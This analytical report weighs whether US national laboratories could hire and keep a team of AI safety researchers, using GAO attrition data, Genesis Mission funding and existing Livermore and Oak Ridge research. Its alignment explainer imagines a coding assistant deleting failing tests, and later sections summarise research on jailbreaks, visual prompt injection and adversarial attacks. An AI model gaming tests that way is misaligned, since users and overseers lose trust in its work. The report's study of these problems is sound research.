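# Recruiting and keeping AI safety researchers at US national laboratories: pay, skills and research culture compared with AI companies

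## The laboratories, their employers and the staffing question

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. They do research in physics, energy, computing and nuclear weapons, and several operate supercomputers that rank among the fastest in the world. Some people want the laboratories to use those machines, and their standing as public institutions, for AI safety research. Critics doubt that the laboratories could hire the researchers, or keep them for long, while AI companies recruit from the same small pool.

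### Who employs the researchers

Most people who work at a national laboratory are not civil servants. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), and the government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. At the FFRDCs, the government pays for the research and usually owns the site, while an outside organisation, the operating contractor, runs the laboratory and employs its staff. The contractor can be a university, as at Berkeley, or a company that several institutions set up for the purpose. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a partnership of the research organisation Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California.

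The set of laboratory profiles that opens with Ames National Laboratory's *At a Glance* (2025) gives staff numbers for fiscal year 2023, in full-time equivalents. Six of the laboratories show the range:

| Laboratory | Main work | Operating contractor | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons | Triad National Security | 11,591 |
| Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapons | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 9,291 |
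| Idaho | Nuclear energy | Battelle Energy Alliance | 6,475 |
| Argonne | Open science | UChicago Argonne | 3,994 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Open science | University of California | 3,804 |
| National Energy Technology Laboratory | Energy technology | None (government-run) | 696 |

Recruitment was one of the original reasons for using contractors. According to the Department of Energy's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the Army Corps of Engineers used such contracts in the Manhattan Project to bring in leading scientists, and Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), a report for the Congressional Research Service, describes a belief, common then and now, that the federal government is too inflexible to recruit and keep scientific talent easily. Because contractors run the laboratories, many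 federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. The civil service pay scale therefore does not prevent 16 of the 17 laboratories from hiring AI researchers, although the government does limit how much of a contractor's pay bill it will reimburse.

The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* goes further and claims that contractors attract leading scientists who probably would not work for a government laboratory. It cites 62 Nobel laureates and hundreds of R&D 100 awards as evidence, but this record does little to predict whether a machine learning researcher with a company offer would choose a laboratory instead.

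Federal employees mostly work in management and oversight. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had about 1,800 federal staff in fiscal year 2022. The contractors at seven of its sites employed about 55,000 people, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024).

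Federal procurement rules also require FFRDCs to work objectively and independently and to be free of organisational conflicts of interest. In return, the government may give them access to sensitive data, including suppliers' proprietary data. That could suit a team that examines companies' models. But the same rules reserve FFRDCs for needs that nobody else can meet as effectively, so a laboratory proposing an alignment team would have to explain why a university or a company could not do the work as well.

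### Weapons laboratories and open-science laboratories

The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, answer to NNSA. Ten others, including Argonne, Berkeley and Oak Ridge, answer to the Department's Office of Science. They are known as the open-science laboratories, and most of their research is unclassified. The remaining four, including Idaho, come under other parts of the Department.

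According to Gallo's figures, the three weapons laboratories spent about $10.7 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, half the total for all 16 contractor-run laboratories.

The distinction matters for staffing because of secrecy. Anyone who works with weapons or weapons design information needs a Q clearance, which resembles a Top Secret clearance and is open only to US citizens. GAO cites the citizenship rule as one reason candidates for the most critical posts are scarce. A researcher at Berkeley who studies a model that anyone can download handles no weapons information, so the rule does not apply to that job. The two groups also review papers differently before publication.

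Part of the difference shows in the number of joint faculty, academics who share their time between a university and the laboratory. In fiscal year 2023 Livermore had 12 and Los Alamos had 33. Argonne and Berkeley, which have far smaller workforces, had 474 and 224. The laboratories may not all count joint faculty in the same way, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The distinction is not absolute, because a weapons laboratory can do some of its work in public. Livermore leads several large open-source software projects, including Spack, a tool for installing scientific software on supercomputers. Still, a finding about one group may not hold for the other. GAO's audit, for example, covers only NNSA sites, including factories, so its findings may not apply to Argonne or Berkeley.

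### Interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Suppose a model that inspects X-ray images of welds does well in testing. A researcher suspects that it relies on the serial number in the corner of each image, because one faulty machine made most of the bad welds. She records the activity inside the network, finds the components that respond to the serial number and switches them off. If the model can no longer pick out the bad welds, it was probably relying on the serial number.

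Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In a simple failure, a user asks a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant might delete the failing tests instead of fixing the program. An alignment researcher would look for a way to train the assistant that rewards fixing the program, then check whether it still takes shortcuts on unfamiliar tasks.

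Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals. Researchers have that access for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect, but outsiders usually lack it for a company's best model. Alignment work like the coding example also requires the means to retrain a model, which takes more computing. The Department is now paying on a large scale for a different kind of work, which uses AI as a tool for science, for example to design alloys or control a fusion reactor.

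### The Genesis Mission

The programme behind that spending is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to federal scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train scientific models and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* site, the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order rests on the President's existing authority, not a new statute, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that it committed no funding. It calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships, with placements at the laboratories,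 but contains no task in interpretability or alignment.

Two months later, in January 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that the country would need to train 100,000 scientists and engineers over the next decade to lead the world in AI-powered science. The plan covers undergraduates through postdoctoral researchers and aims to teach them AI combined with a scientific or engineering discipline. More than 270 organisations and individuals answered the request for ideas, and the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) summarises their answers. Some respondents proposed joint appointments and staff exchanges. Others, including Rutgers and Virginia Tech, asked for teaching in responsible AI, by which they meant matters such as ethics, bias screening and governance. The plan could enlarge the pool from which laboratories hire safety researchers,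 but it doesn't set aside any graduates for them, and the Department expects graduates to fill private as well as government jobs.

A year on, the Mission has projects and partners but no settled budget. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported $320 million in first awards, largely to the laboratories. An open call then drew more than 5,000 proposals, which Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science who leads the Mission, said was a record for the Department (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The Department chose nearly 300 of them in July (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The October round brought the first year's total to 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

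By late November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion between them, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and the like. Those figures come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, which also describes a much cooler reception in Congress:

- Congress had passed no fiscal 2027 money for the Mission.
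- Both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department's AI and quantum office.
- A Senate draft allowed at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices.
- The laboratories were running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that would expire on 11 December.

Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was holding the Mission back. In the interview *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission. He has also asked Congress to establish the Mission in law. Without such a law, a later president could revoke the order.

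### The argument over staffing

An AI company can offer a good interpretability researcher more money than a laboratory can, and can make the offer sooner because no project sponsor or government office has to agree first. The company also decides for itself what to publish and when. Its researchers can look inside its newest models, whereas researchers at a laboratory would use such models on terms that a company sets. Oak Ridge researchers, for example, connected Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and improves computer code, to their Frontier supercomputer through an early-access programme, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. A bigger salary budget would narrow the pay gap but wouldn't change who owns the models, and the researchers a laboratory most wants may be the ones who care most about that.

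The head of NNSA told Congress in 2023 that many experienced employees had left the agency and its contractors for industries that paid better or were more appealing. Contractors told GAO that they had trouble offering competitive salaries and benefits, and some complained about how long NNSA took to approve improvements. These complaints concern the whole weapons workforce, including technicians, so they show a general pay problem but not how large it is for AI researchers.

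Laboratory jobs are not fully secure either. After the White House proposed deep cuts for fiscal 2026, Utility Dive relayed reports that Pacific Northwest and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) were each considering about 1,000 layoffs. The proposal would have cut Pacific Northwest's funding from $829 million to $548 million. The layoffs were contingency plans for a proposed budget, but a researcher weighing two job offers would notice them.

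The best argument in the laboratories' favor is that they need very few people. A team of twelve would be about 0.3% of Berkeley's staff and 0.1% of Los Alamos's. Each laboratory has to find only a dozen good researchers who would rather do public work, or who want to study AI systems without working for the company that sells them. It doesn't have to outbid the companies for most of the field. The hiring record is also better than the complaints suggest. GAO found that NNSA's contractors generally met their planned staffing levels from fiscal 2018 to 2022, and lost staff at rates close to the government's and well below industry's. That record covers every occupation, though, and it ends before AI companies were hiring at their present scale.

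The laboratories can also offer recruits supercomputers that few university groups can match. Livermore's El Capitan runs at 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion calculations a second, and Argonne's Aurora is also an exascale machine. But El Capitan is used mainly for simulation in Livermore's national security work, and a safety team would have to compete for time on it.

The companies' donated model access helps less than its dollar value suggests. Researchers can test how a frontier model behaves by sending it questions, but this is nearly useless for studying the model's internal computations unless the company also gives them access to the parameters. An interpretability team at a laboratory would therefore probably start with open-weight models, and a candidate's view of the job may depend on whether she thinks those models are close enough to the frontier to be interesting.

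Laboratory staff already do some work related to AI safety research. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free toolkit for scientists who use AI coding tools, from a team whose leaders work at Pacific Northwest and Berkeley. The toolkit includes guidance on AI safety and on evaluating and monitoring agents, but this work is quite different from interpretability research.

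### Twelve researchers for three years

This argument is easier to settle for a single team than for the laboratories and AI safety in general. The test is whether a laboratory could hire, equip and keep about a dozen capable researchers for three years.

"Capable" means able to produce interpretability or alignment results that specialists elsewhere would use. Moving twelve existing staff onto a new project code would count only if they could do that. Equipping the team means providing regular computing time, models whose internals they can study, and engineers to keep the experiments running. Three years is long enough for a research programme to produce results, but the team would have to keep its funding through at least three annual federal budgets.

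A laboratory can keep its team despite some turnover if the replacements are as good as the people who leave. If a tenth of a team of twelve leaves each year and the laboratory replaces nobody, about nine remain after three years. If a quarter leaves each year, about five remain, and staying at twelve would mean hiring three people a year in the same job market the others left for.

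## How many people the laboratories lose and how many offers are accepted

The best public evidence on how many people leave the laboratories is GAO's May 2024 audit of NNSA's contractors. It covers six contractors at seven sites: the three weapons laboratories, the Nevada National Security Site and three production plants. GAO left out an eighth site, Savannah River, because a different Department of Energy office managed its contract.

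GAO collected each contractor's staffing plans, attrition rates and records of job offers, asked how the contractor had calculated them, and looked for errors. It also interviewed contractor representatives and NNSA officials about recruitment and sorted their answers into themes. Most of the records cover fiscal 2018 to 2022, and the attrition data extend to 2023.

### Staffing, attrition and accepted offers

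Six of the seven sites plan for a staffing level each year. None fell below 93% of its plan, and most reached 100% or close to it in most years. The seventh site tracks new hires instead, and in fiscal 2022 it hired 15% more people than planned.

But contractors write these plans and may revise them during the year as funding and workloads change, so a site can meet its target partly by changing it. Site totals also reveal little about small groups. Twelve unfilled machine learning posts, for example, would barely affect the figures for Los Alamos. Contractors told GAO that they had trouble meeting hiring goals for some scientists and engineers. The plans may also understate what the laboratories need. In July 2026 GAO found that NNSA had never fully assessed how much its science and engineering workforce would cost over the next 20 years. Contractors had asked for an extra $1.2 billion a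 year, but NNSA officials thought the estimates were unreliable and had no plans to analyse them further.

Contractors generally calculate attrition by dividing the number of people who left during a year by the number employed at its start. Between fiscal 2018 and 2023, the rates ranged from 5.3% to over 12% at six sites and from 3.6% to 10.1% at the seventh, which counts by calendar year. One contractor starts to worry when its rate reaches 10%. Most sites lost fewer people in 2020, when the pandemic made workers cautious, and more in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans quit their jobs. NNSA officials said the rate then fell from over 10% to around 8% in fiscal 2023. They credited a mid-year pay rise in 2022, but attrition also fell elsewhere in government and industry, so the raise may explain only part of the drop.

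Retirements made up between a quarter and more than half of the departures. Few AI safety researchers are near retirement age, so a site's overall departure rate exaggerates a safety team's risk of losing people to retirement. If 8% of a site's staff left and half of those departures were retirements, only 4% of the staff left for another job or some other reason.

Attrition is far lower at the contractors than in industry, but the two rates cover different kinds of workers. GAO could not find an industry that matched the contractors, so it used the Bureau of Labor Statistics category for professional and business services. Between 58% and 65% of workers in that category leave each year, including seasonal and short-term workers. One contractor gave GAO a second set of figures that included its own temporary staff, and its attrition rate more than doubled, to about 25%. Federal agencies are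 a closer comparison because their rates cover permanent full-time staff.

External candidates accepted between 80% and 93% of the contractors' job offers from fiscal 2018 to 2022. NNSA generally regards a rate near 80% as good. Candidates who declined gave pay, location and slow hiring among their reasons, and at one site they often had another offer.

The acceptance rate leaves out everyone who never applied. Suppose 100 people in the country could do a certain interpretability job. Ninety never consider a laboratory, ten apply, five receive offers and four accept. The laboratory's acceptance rate is 80%, but it has hired only four of the 100. A laboratory could also raise its rate by making offers only to people who seem certain to accept. The rate helps recruiters estimate how many offers they must make once candidates have applied, but it doesn't measure how many of the best researchers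 would want the job.

### Newer figures from NNSA

NNSA's yearly plan to Congress, the *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), reports that contractor turnover fell from 10.56% in fiscal 2022 to 6.71% in fiscal 2023, mainly because voluntary departures dropped by more than a third.

The 6.71% and GAO's "around 8%" refer to the same year. NNSA divides departures by the average of the headcounts at the start and end of the year, which lowers the rate when a workforce is growing. By GAO's method, 6.71% would be only about 7%. NNSA also excluded 1,170 people whose fixed terms on a uranium facility had expired, whereas the rates in GAO's audit generally include term employees. That exclusion lowered NNSA's rate by about two percentage points, enough to explain the rest of the gap.

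NNSA's plan lists 2,950 departures in fiscal 2023, which would be only about 5% of a contractor workforce that averaged roughly 58,000. This count and the attrition rate probably cover different groups of staff. For planning, 8% is a reasonable and slightly cautious estimate of attrition that year.

NNSA does not appear to have published a later turnover rate. The Department of Energy (2025) promised a fiscal 2026 stockpile plan in its budget request, but in December 2025 the web page for the series, NNSA's *Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan (SSMP)* (2024), still showed the 2025 edition, and GAO was still citing that edition in July 2026. The department's budget requests give newer headcounts of about 65,500 contractor employees (fiscal 2026) and about 60,000 people at NNSA's laboratories, plants and sites (fiscal 2027). The two requests may not count the same people, and headcounts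 alone don't measure how many people left.

The 2023 figures also come from a good year for the laboratories. Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil, told a conference in January 2024 that the Californian technology market was a little cooler than a year earlier and that her laboratory was in "quite a good place", according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs, directors say* (2024). NNSA also lists layoffs at technology companies among the possible reasons that fewer people left. The 2023 rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many AI staff would leave.

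### Departures after three to seven years

At the same conference, Sandia's director, James Peery, said that pay at the laboratories was getting closer to the market but that people were still "disproportionately leaving between three and seven years". He gave no attrition rate, and he was speaking about the laboratory's staff in general.

His remark seems to conflict with NNSA's finding that employees with less than five years at their site leave at a lower rate than longer-serving employees. Both could be true if few people leave in their first two or three years and many leave soon afterwards. The longer-serving group also includes the retirees, who raise its rate. New staff matter either way, because in September 2023 more than half of the workforce had been at their current site for less than five years.

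Peery's pattern is mildly encouraging for a three-year project, since most of the team might stay until the end, but it is worse for a laboratory that wants a permanent group. By the third year a researcher knows the supercomputer, has results to show and can train others, which also makes her more attractive to a company. Thomas Mason, the director of Los Alamos, complained similarly about weapons staff who leave just as they become proficient. He thought the chance to change fields within one laboratory would persuade some people to stay. That could help keep an AI researcher who also likes physics or materials science, but it offers little to one who wants to spend her career on alignment.

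### Gaps in the records

NNSA's contractors carry out exit surveys, but NNSA does not collect the results. It can see how many people left Livermore in a year, but not why they left or how many went to technology companies. If most left because of housing costs, a more interesting research programme would do little to retain their replacements.

NNSA does not collect data on how long contractors take to fill posts either. Officials told GAO that they would like to, because they had heard that slow hiring was a problem. Such delays would quickly affect a small team. If a twelve-person team lost a quarter of its members each year and took nine months to replace each one, about two posts would be empty at any time. If it lost 8% each year, the average would be less than one.

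GAO recommended that NNSA work out what information it needs to oversee recruitment and retention. By April 2025 NNSA had created a template for collecting consistent workforce figures from its contractors, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in January 2026.

A search found no attrition rate for AI or computing staff, which would be the most useful figure here. NNSA lists cybersecurity and science, technology, engineering and mathematics among the fields where hiring and retention are hardest, because companies offer qualified people high salaries and flexible work, but it does not give separate rates for these fields. *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a National Academies study of NNSA's future supercomputing, includes a chapter on workforce needs and notes that NNSA already runs several programmes to fill critical gaps. AI researchers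 probably leave at a higher rate than the average employee, but any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

NNSA's plan also leaves out Argonne and Berkeley, so a team at either laboratory would need that laboratory's own figures, preferably for computing staff and with retirements counted separately.

### Turnover at AI companies

AI companies also struggle to keep senior researchers, even at salaries that no laboratory could pay. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind most language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* also reported that Barret Zoph was leaving OpenAI for the second time.

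The next month, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and soon afterwards The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Meta had spent heavily on recruits for its superintelligence group and then quickly lost several of them, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Some researchers were moving to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies went public. Others cared more about computing power, influence over what a company builds, or freedom to follow their own technical approach.

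These stories are about famous people, and neither article gives a turnover rate for any company. Less well-known research engineers may change jobs more or less often than Shazeer. Still, the departures show that people sometimes leave even when they are very highly paid, which weakens the argument that a laboratory would lose its researchers simply because it pays less. A laboratory might keep some of them by offering the freedom and computing time they would otherwise look for elsewhere.

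But the researchers in these stories mostly moved from one AI company to another, and none of the destinations Axios names is a public laboratory, so turnover at the companies does not by itself bring recruits to laboratories such as Argonne. A company that loses a senior researcher can also try to hire a replacement from a rival by offering shares, whereas a laboratory has to find someone who will accept a laboratory salary.

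### A team of twelve at four attrition rates

The table shows how a team of twelve would shrink if the laboratory replaced nobody who left. The first three attrition rates come from GAO's audit and are the lowest at any of the six sites, the approximate rate for fiscal 2023, and a rate near the highest. The fourth, 25%, is an assumed rate for a team that AI companies actively recruit from and was not measured at any laboratory or company. The number remaining after three years is 12 × (1 − rate)³.

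| Yearly attrition | Left after one year | After two years | After three years | Hires a year to stay at twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 11.4 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| 8% | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 12% | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.0 |

At 8% attrition, the nine people who remain could probably finish a research programme, if the right nine stay. At 25%, five remain, and the laboratory would have to drop some of the work or keep recruiting throughout.

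A small team's losses can differ widely from these averages. If each member independently has an 8% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all twelve stay for three years is about 5%, and the chance that five or more leave is about 10%. Departures are unlikely to be independent. Axios notes that one prominent departure can prompt others, and if the team's leader left, two or three colleagues could easily follow. A laboratory would do well to have at least two people who could lead the work.

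Higher attrition also means more recruiting. Keeping twelve posts filled for three years takes about 15 hires, including the original team, at 8% annual attrition and about 21 at 25%. If candidates accept 80% of offers, the low end of GAO's range, the laboratory would have to make about 19 offers at the lower attrition rate and 26 at the higher one. AI researchers with company offers may well accept less often. If they accepted only half, the laboratory would have to make 42 offers to qualified candidates at the higher attrition rate.

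## AI safety and interpretability groups the laboratories already have

A laboratory that already employs a few suitable researchers doesn't have to recruit all twelve. Researchers at Livermore (LLNL) published papers in 2025 and 2026 on attacks against AI models, model uncertainty, and what happens inside models. Oak Ridge (ORNL) runs a center that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems. Neither laboratory appears to have a group that works only on interpretability or alignment.

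### Livermore

The Machine Intelligence Group, part of Livermore's Center for Applied Scientific Computing, has advertised for a postdoctoral researcher in "AI Safety & Security". The job described in LLNL's *Machine Learning* includes making models safer and more trustworthy, but also building models for materials science or biology and helping to write grant proposals, so an interpretability researcher who took it could spend much of her time on scientific models. The appointment lasts at most three years, so someone hired at the start of a three-year programme would have to find a permanent post by the end of it.

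The center has also sought research engineers. LLNL's *Machine Learning Research Engineer* advertisement lists AI safety, robustness, uncertainty and interpretability as examples of fundamental research, alongside applied problems such as high-energy-density physics. Neither advertisement gives the size of the team.

Bhavya Kailkhura leads the "Safe and Responsible AI" area of Livermore's Data Science Institute. According to LLNL's *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he came as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoc in 2016 and joined the permanent staff in 2018. He has therefore stayed beyond the three-to-seven-year period when Sandia's director saw many departures. One career is weak evidence about retention, but other laboratories could copy the route from intern to staff scientist.

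Kailkhura's team works with Livermore's specialists in materials, biology and energetics (the study of explosives and propellants) to develop ways to evaluate and stress-test models and align them with the laboratory's scientific and security objectives. This alignment work overlaps with research at AI companies, but a Livermore sponsor would probably care more about whether a materials model gives wrong answers than whether a chatbot deceives its users.

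The Center for Applied Scientific Computing also has a programme in robust machine learning, for applications where a wrong decision could endanger people or cost a lot of money. LLNL highlights two papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one on model failure and one on robustness. It also hosted a workshop where the Department's laboratories, universities and companies discussed their strategies for safe AI.

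### Oak Ridge and other laboratories

Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) studies threats that already exist as governments and companies adopt AI, according to ORNL's announcement of the center. SoS-VO's *ORNL Launches Center for AI Security Research* lists the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's science office among the center's federal partners.

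CAISER's researchers attack AI systems to find out how they fail. They might, for example, alter a satellite image slightly and see whether a model still recognises the buildings in it. ORNL's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes two of their tools: Photon, which assesses vulnerabilities on exascale computers, and Lantern, an interactive toolbox for attacks. The center can use Frontier to test a model with enormous numbers of inputs in parallel, and few other kinds of safety work benefit so obviously from a supercomputer.

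Some of the center's work is further from AI safety research. Its director, Edmon Begoli, named security assessments and TinyML (machine learning models small enough for low-power devices) as priorities in GovCIO Media's *Inside Oak Ridge National Lab’s Pioneer Approach to AI*. The research lead, Amir Sadovnik, runs projects on AI risk, adversarial attacks and the vulnerabilities of large language models. He previously taught at the University of Tennessee, according to ORNL's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*, so at least one senior person at the center left a university post for a laboratory.

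ORNL calls CAISER the nation's premier center of its kind, but its page on the center includes no headcount, budget or list of papers to support that claim. A candidate would want to ask how many of the center's staff work on language models and how many work on drones, satellite images and small devices.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had one accepted poster at ICML in July 2026, a position paper in which Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz argue that AI researchers should lead the technical work on arms control for military AI. According to PNNL's *International Conference on Machine Learning 2026*, they think that research on superintelligent AI may not address nearer military risks, and that the history of nuclear deterrence could guide work on verification. The paper draws on expertise that few AI companies have, but it is an argument about policy and research priorities, not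 a study of a model.

At the same conference, Livermore had three posters and seven workshop papers. Berkeley Lab also sent researchers to NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, in December 2025. Taking part in these conferences is evidence of machine learning expertise but not of safety research. Los Alamos works on AI risk assessment, and Sandia and Argonne may have relevant staff, so the number of safety researchers at Livermore and Oak Ridge is a minimum for all the laboratories.

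### A study of features inside a vision model

Livermore researchers wrote the laboratory's most detailed recent interpretability paper with the University of California, San Diego. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool, find concepts that people can both understand and use to control a model.

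A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It converts the activity of one layer, v, into a much longer list of features, z, and then uses the list to reconstruct the original activity:

z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices that the autoencoder learns, b is an offset, and σ sets most features to zero. Training rewards a reconstruction v̂ that is close to v while using few active features. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept. LLNL's examples for a picture of a cat are fur, pointed ears, paws and whiskers.

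The researchers trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then scored every feature in two ways:

- **Interpretability.** An automatic tool compared the feature's activity across many images with how well each image matched each of 1,197 concepts. It gave the feature the best-fitting concept as a label, and the closeness of the fit became the score.
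- **Steerability.** The team gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP, turned the feature up to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The score measured how close LLaVA's answer was in meaning to the feature's label.

One version of the steering test switches off every feature except the one being tested. In that version, a feature labelled "bathroom" made LLaVA answer "bathroom", and one labelled "chocolate syrup" made it answer "cookie".

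Only 18.8% of the features scored above average on both measures, while 36.3% scored below average on both. These shares depend partly on the team's choice of the average as the cut-off. The autoencoder's missing concepts are a more serious problem. It had features for 96.3% of the 1,197 mostly simple visual concepts but for only 28% of 20,000 common English words. It also missed 27% and 45% of the concepts in two sets based on ImageNet, the image collection it was trained on. A safety team looking for a particular concept therefore can't assume that an autoencoder has a feature for it.

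To fix this, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring features and kept about 30,000. They then added new features for concepts that a user names in advance and trained them to do three things: restore the accuracy lost through the deletions, respond to the right concept, and change the output when someone turns them up. The average scores for LLaVA were as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
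|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New features | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

On average, the method raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two vision-language models, including LLaVA, and an image generator. The image generator's steerability rose by only 2.1%.

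Most of the improvement in LLaVA's averages comes from deleting weak features. The kept features score 0.238 for interpretability, and adding the new ones raises the average only to 0.244 and slightly lowers average steerability. The main benefit of the new features is that users can ask for a concept the original autoencoder missed.

The team trained the new features on a single Nvidia H100 processor, and its tests used language models with about 7 and 9 billion parameters. A university group with one good graphics processor could do similar work, so a laboratory couldn't rely on its supercomputer to attract researchers for studies of this size. Larger models or many autoencoders at once would need much more computing power.

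### Studies of attacks and uncertainty

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can resist attacks better by using more computation when it answers. This matters because developers can adjust that computation after training, whereas making a model robust during training requires them to anticipate the attacks.

The team tried attacks that transfer from one model to another, which don't require access to the target's internals, and visual prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an image. For some experiments, Livermore's Brian Bartoldson further trained InternVL 3.5, an open-weight vision-language model, on examples designed to fool it. He also used budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons before answering. The paper appeared as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in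 April 2026.

*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), which Kailkhura co-wrote, describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The defence works on individual layers of the model and targets affirmative tokens, words such as "Sure" that a model uses when it starts to comply. This is robustness research, but it requires access to the model's internals. According to LLNL, Livermore researchers also had a paper in an ICLR 2025 workshop on trust in language models. It covers AegisLLM, a defence that uses several AI agents.

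Other Livermore work tries to explain why a language model's answers are uncertain. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates three causes, all of which can affect a question like "When did the Cambridge team win?" The question is ambiguous, because Cambridge has many teams and there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts. The model may also lack the relevant fact. Even if it has the fact, it picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change from one attempt to the next.

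Each cause has a different remedy: a clarifying question, a search for missing information, or a change in how the model samples its words. The paper illustrates the method with trivia questions put to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, and finds that the main cause of uncertainty changes with the task and the model's size. LLNL lists two of its staff, Kowshik Thopalli and Vivek Narayanaswamy, as authors. Both also worked on the autoencoder paper.

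### How much of the work studies model internals

Livermore's conference papers give a rough idea of how much safety research it does. Its researchers had 20 papers at NeurIPS in December 2025, according to LLNL, followed by six at ICLR and ten at ICML. LLNL also lists two at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. Sorted by title, the 38 papers fall into these groups:

| Kind of work | Papers |
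|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | 2 |
| Robustness to attack | 1 |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | 0 |
| Study of model internals | 2 |
| Other machine learning research | 33 |

One of the two uncertainty papers is about cloud physics, and the other is the language-model study. Sorting by title is imprecise. A broader count would add a method for watermarking datasets, a test of whether coding agents can produce formally verified programs, and a benchmark of chemistry models on unfamiliar molecules, raising the safety total from five to eight of the 38. None of these three is mainly about a model's internals.

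Company interpretability teams are mostly interested in the internals of language models, which Livermore's two papers on model internals only partly cover. The autoencoder paper examines the part of the system that processes images, not the language model that writes the answer. The other, a workshop paper on mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out a network's computations step by step), is about prompts for vision-language models. The methods should transfer to language models, but a new team would still have to learn the problems specific to them.

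Laboratories may be evaluating dangerous capabilities even though the count of conference papers on them is zero. Tests for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge may lead to confidential reports for a company or agency instead. Conference lists are therefore a poor measure of that work, and of much of what CAISER does.

### Whether a nucleus exists

At least seven Livermore researchers, more than half of a team of twelve, have worked on the papers about attacks, language-model uncertainty and model internals: Bartoldson, Kailkhura, Shusen Liu, Tavish McDonald, Narayanaswamy, Wesam Sakla and Thopalli. But only Liu, Narayanaswamy, Sakla and Thopalli worked on the two internals papers, and safety may not be anyone's full-time job. Kailkhura is an author of 13 of the 38 conference papers and Bartoldson of 11, but for each of them only one, the study of attacks, falls into the four safety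 categories. Many of the others are about training language models or making them more efficient.

Moving all seven to a safety team would take them away from that work, and their current project leaders might reasonably object.

These researchers meet the standard of the main conferences. The autoencoder paper and the study of attacks both appeared in main programmes, which are usually harder to get into than workshops. The other three safety papers in the table were workshop papers.

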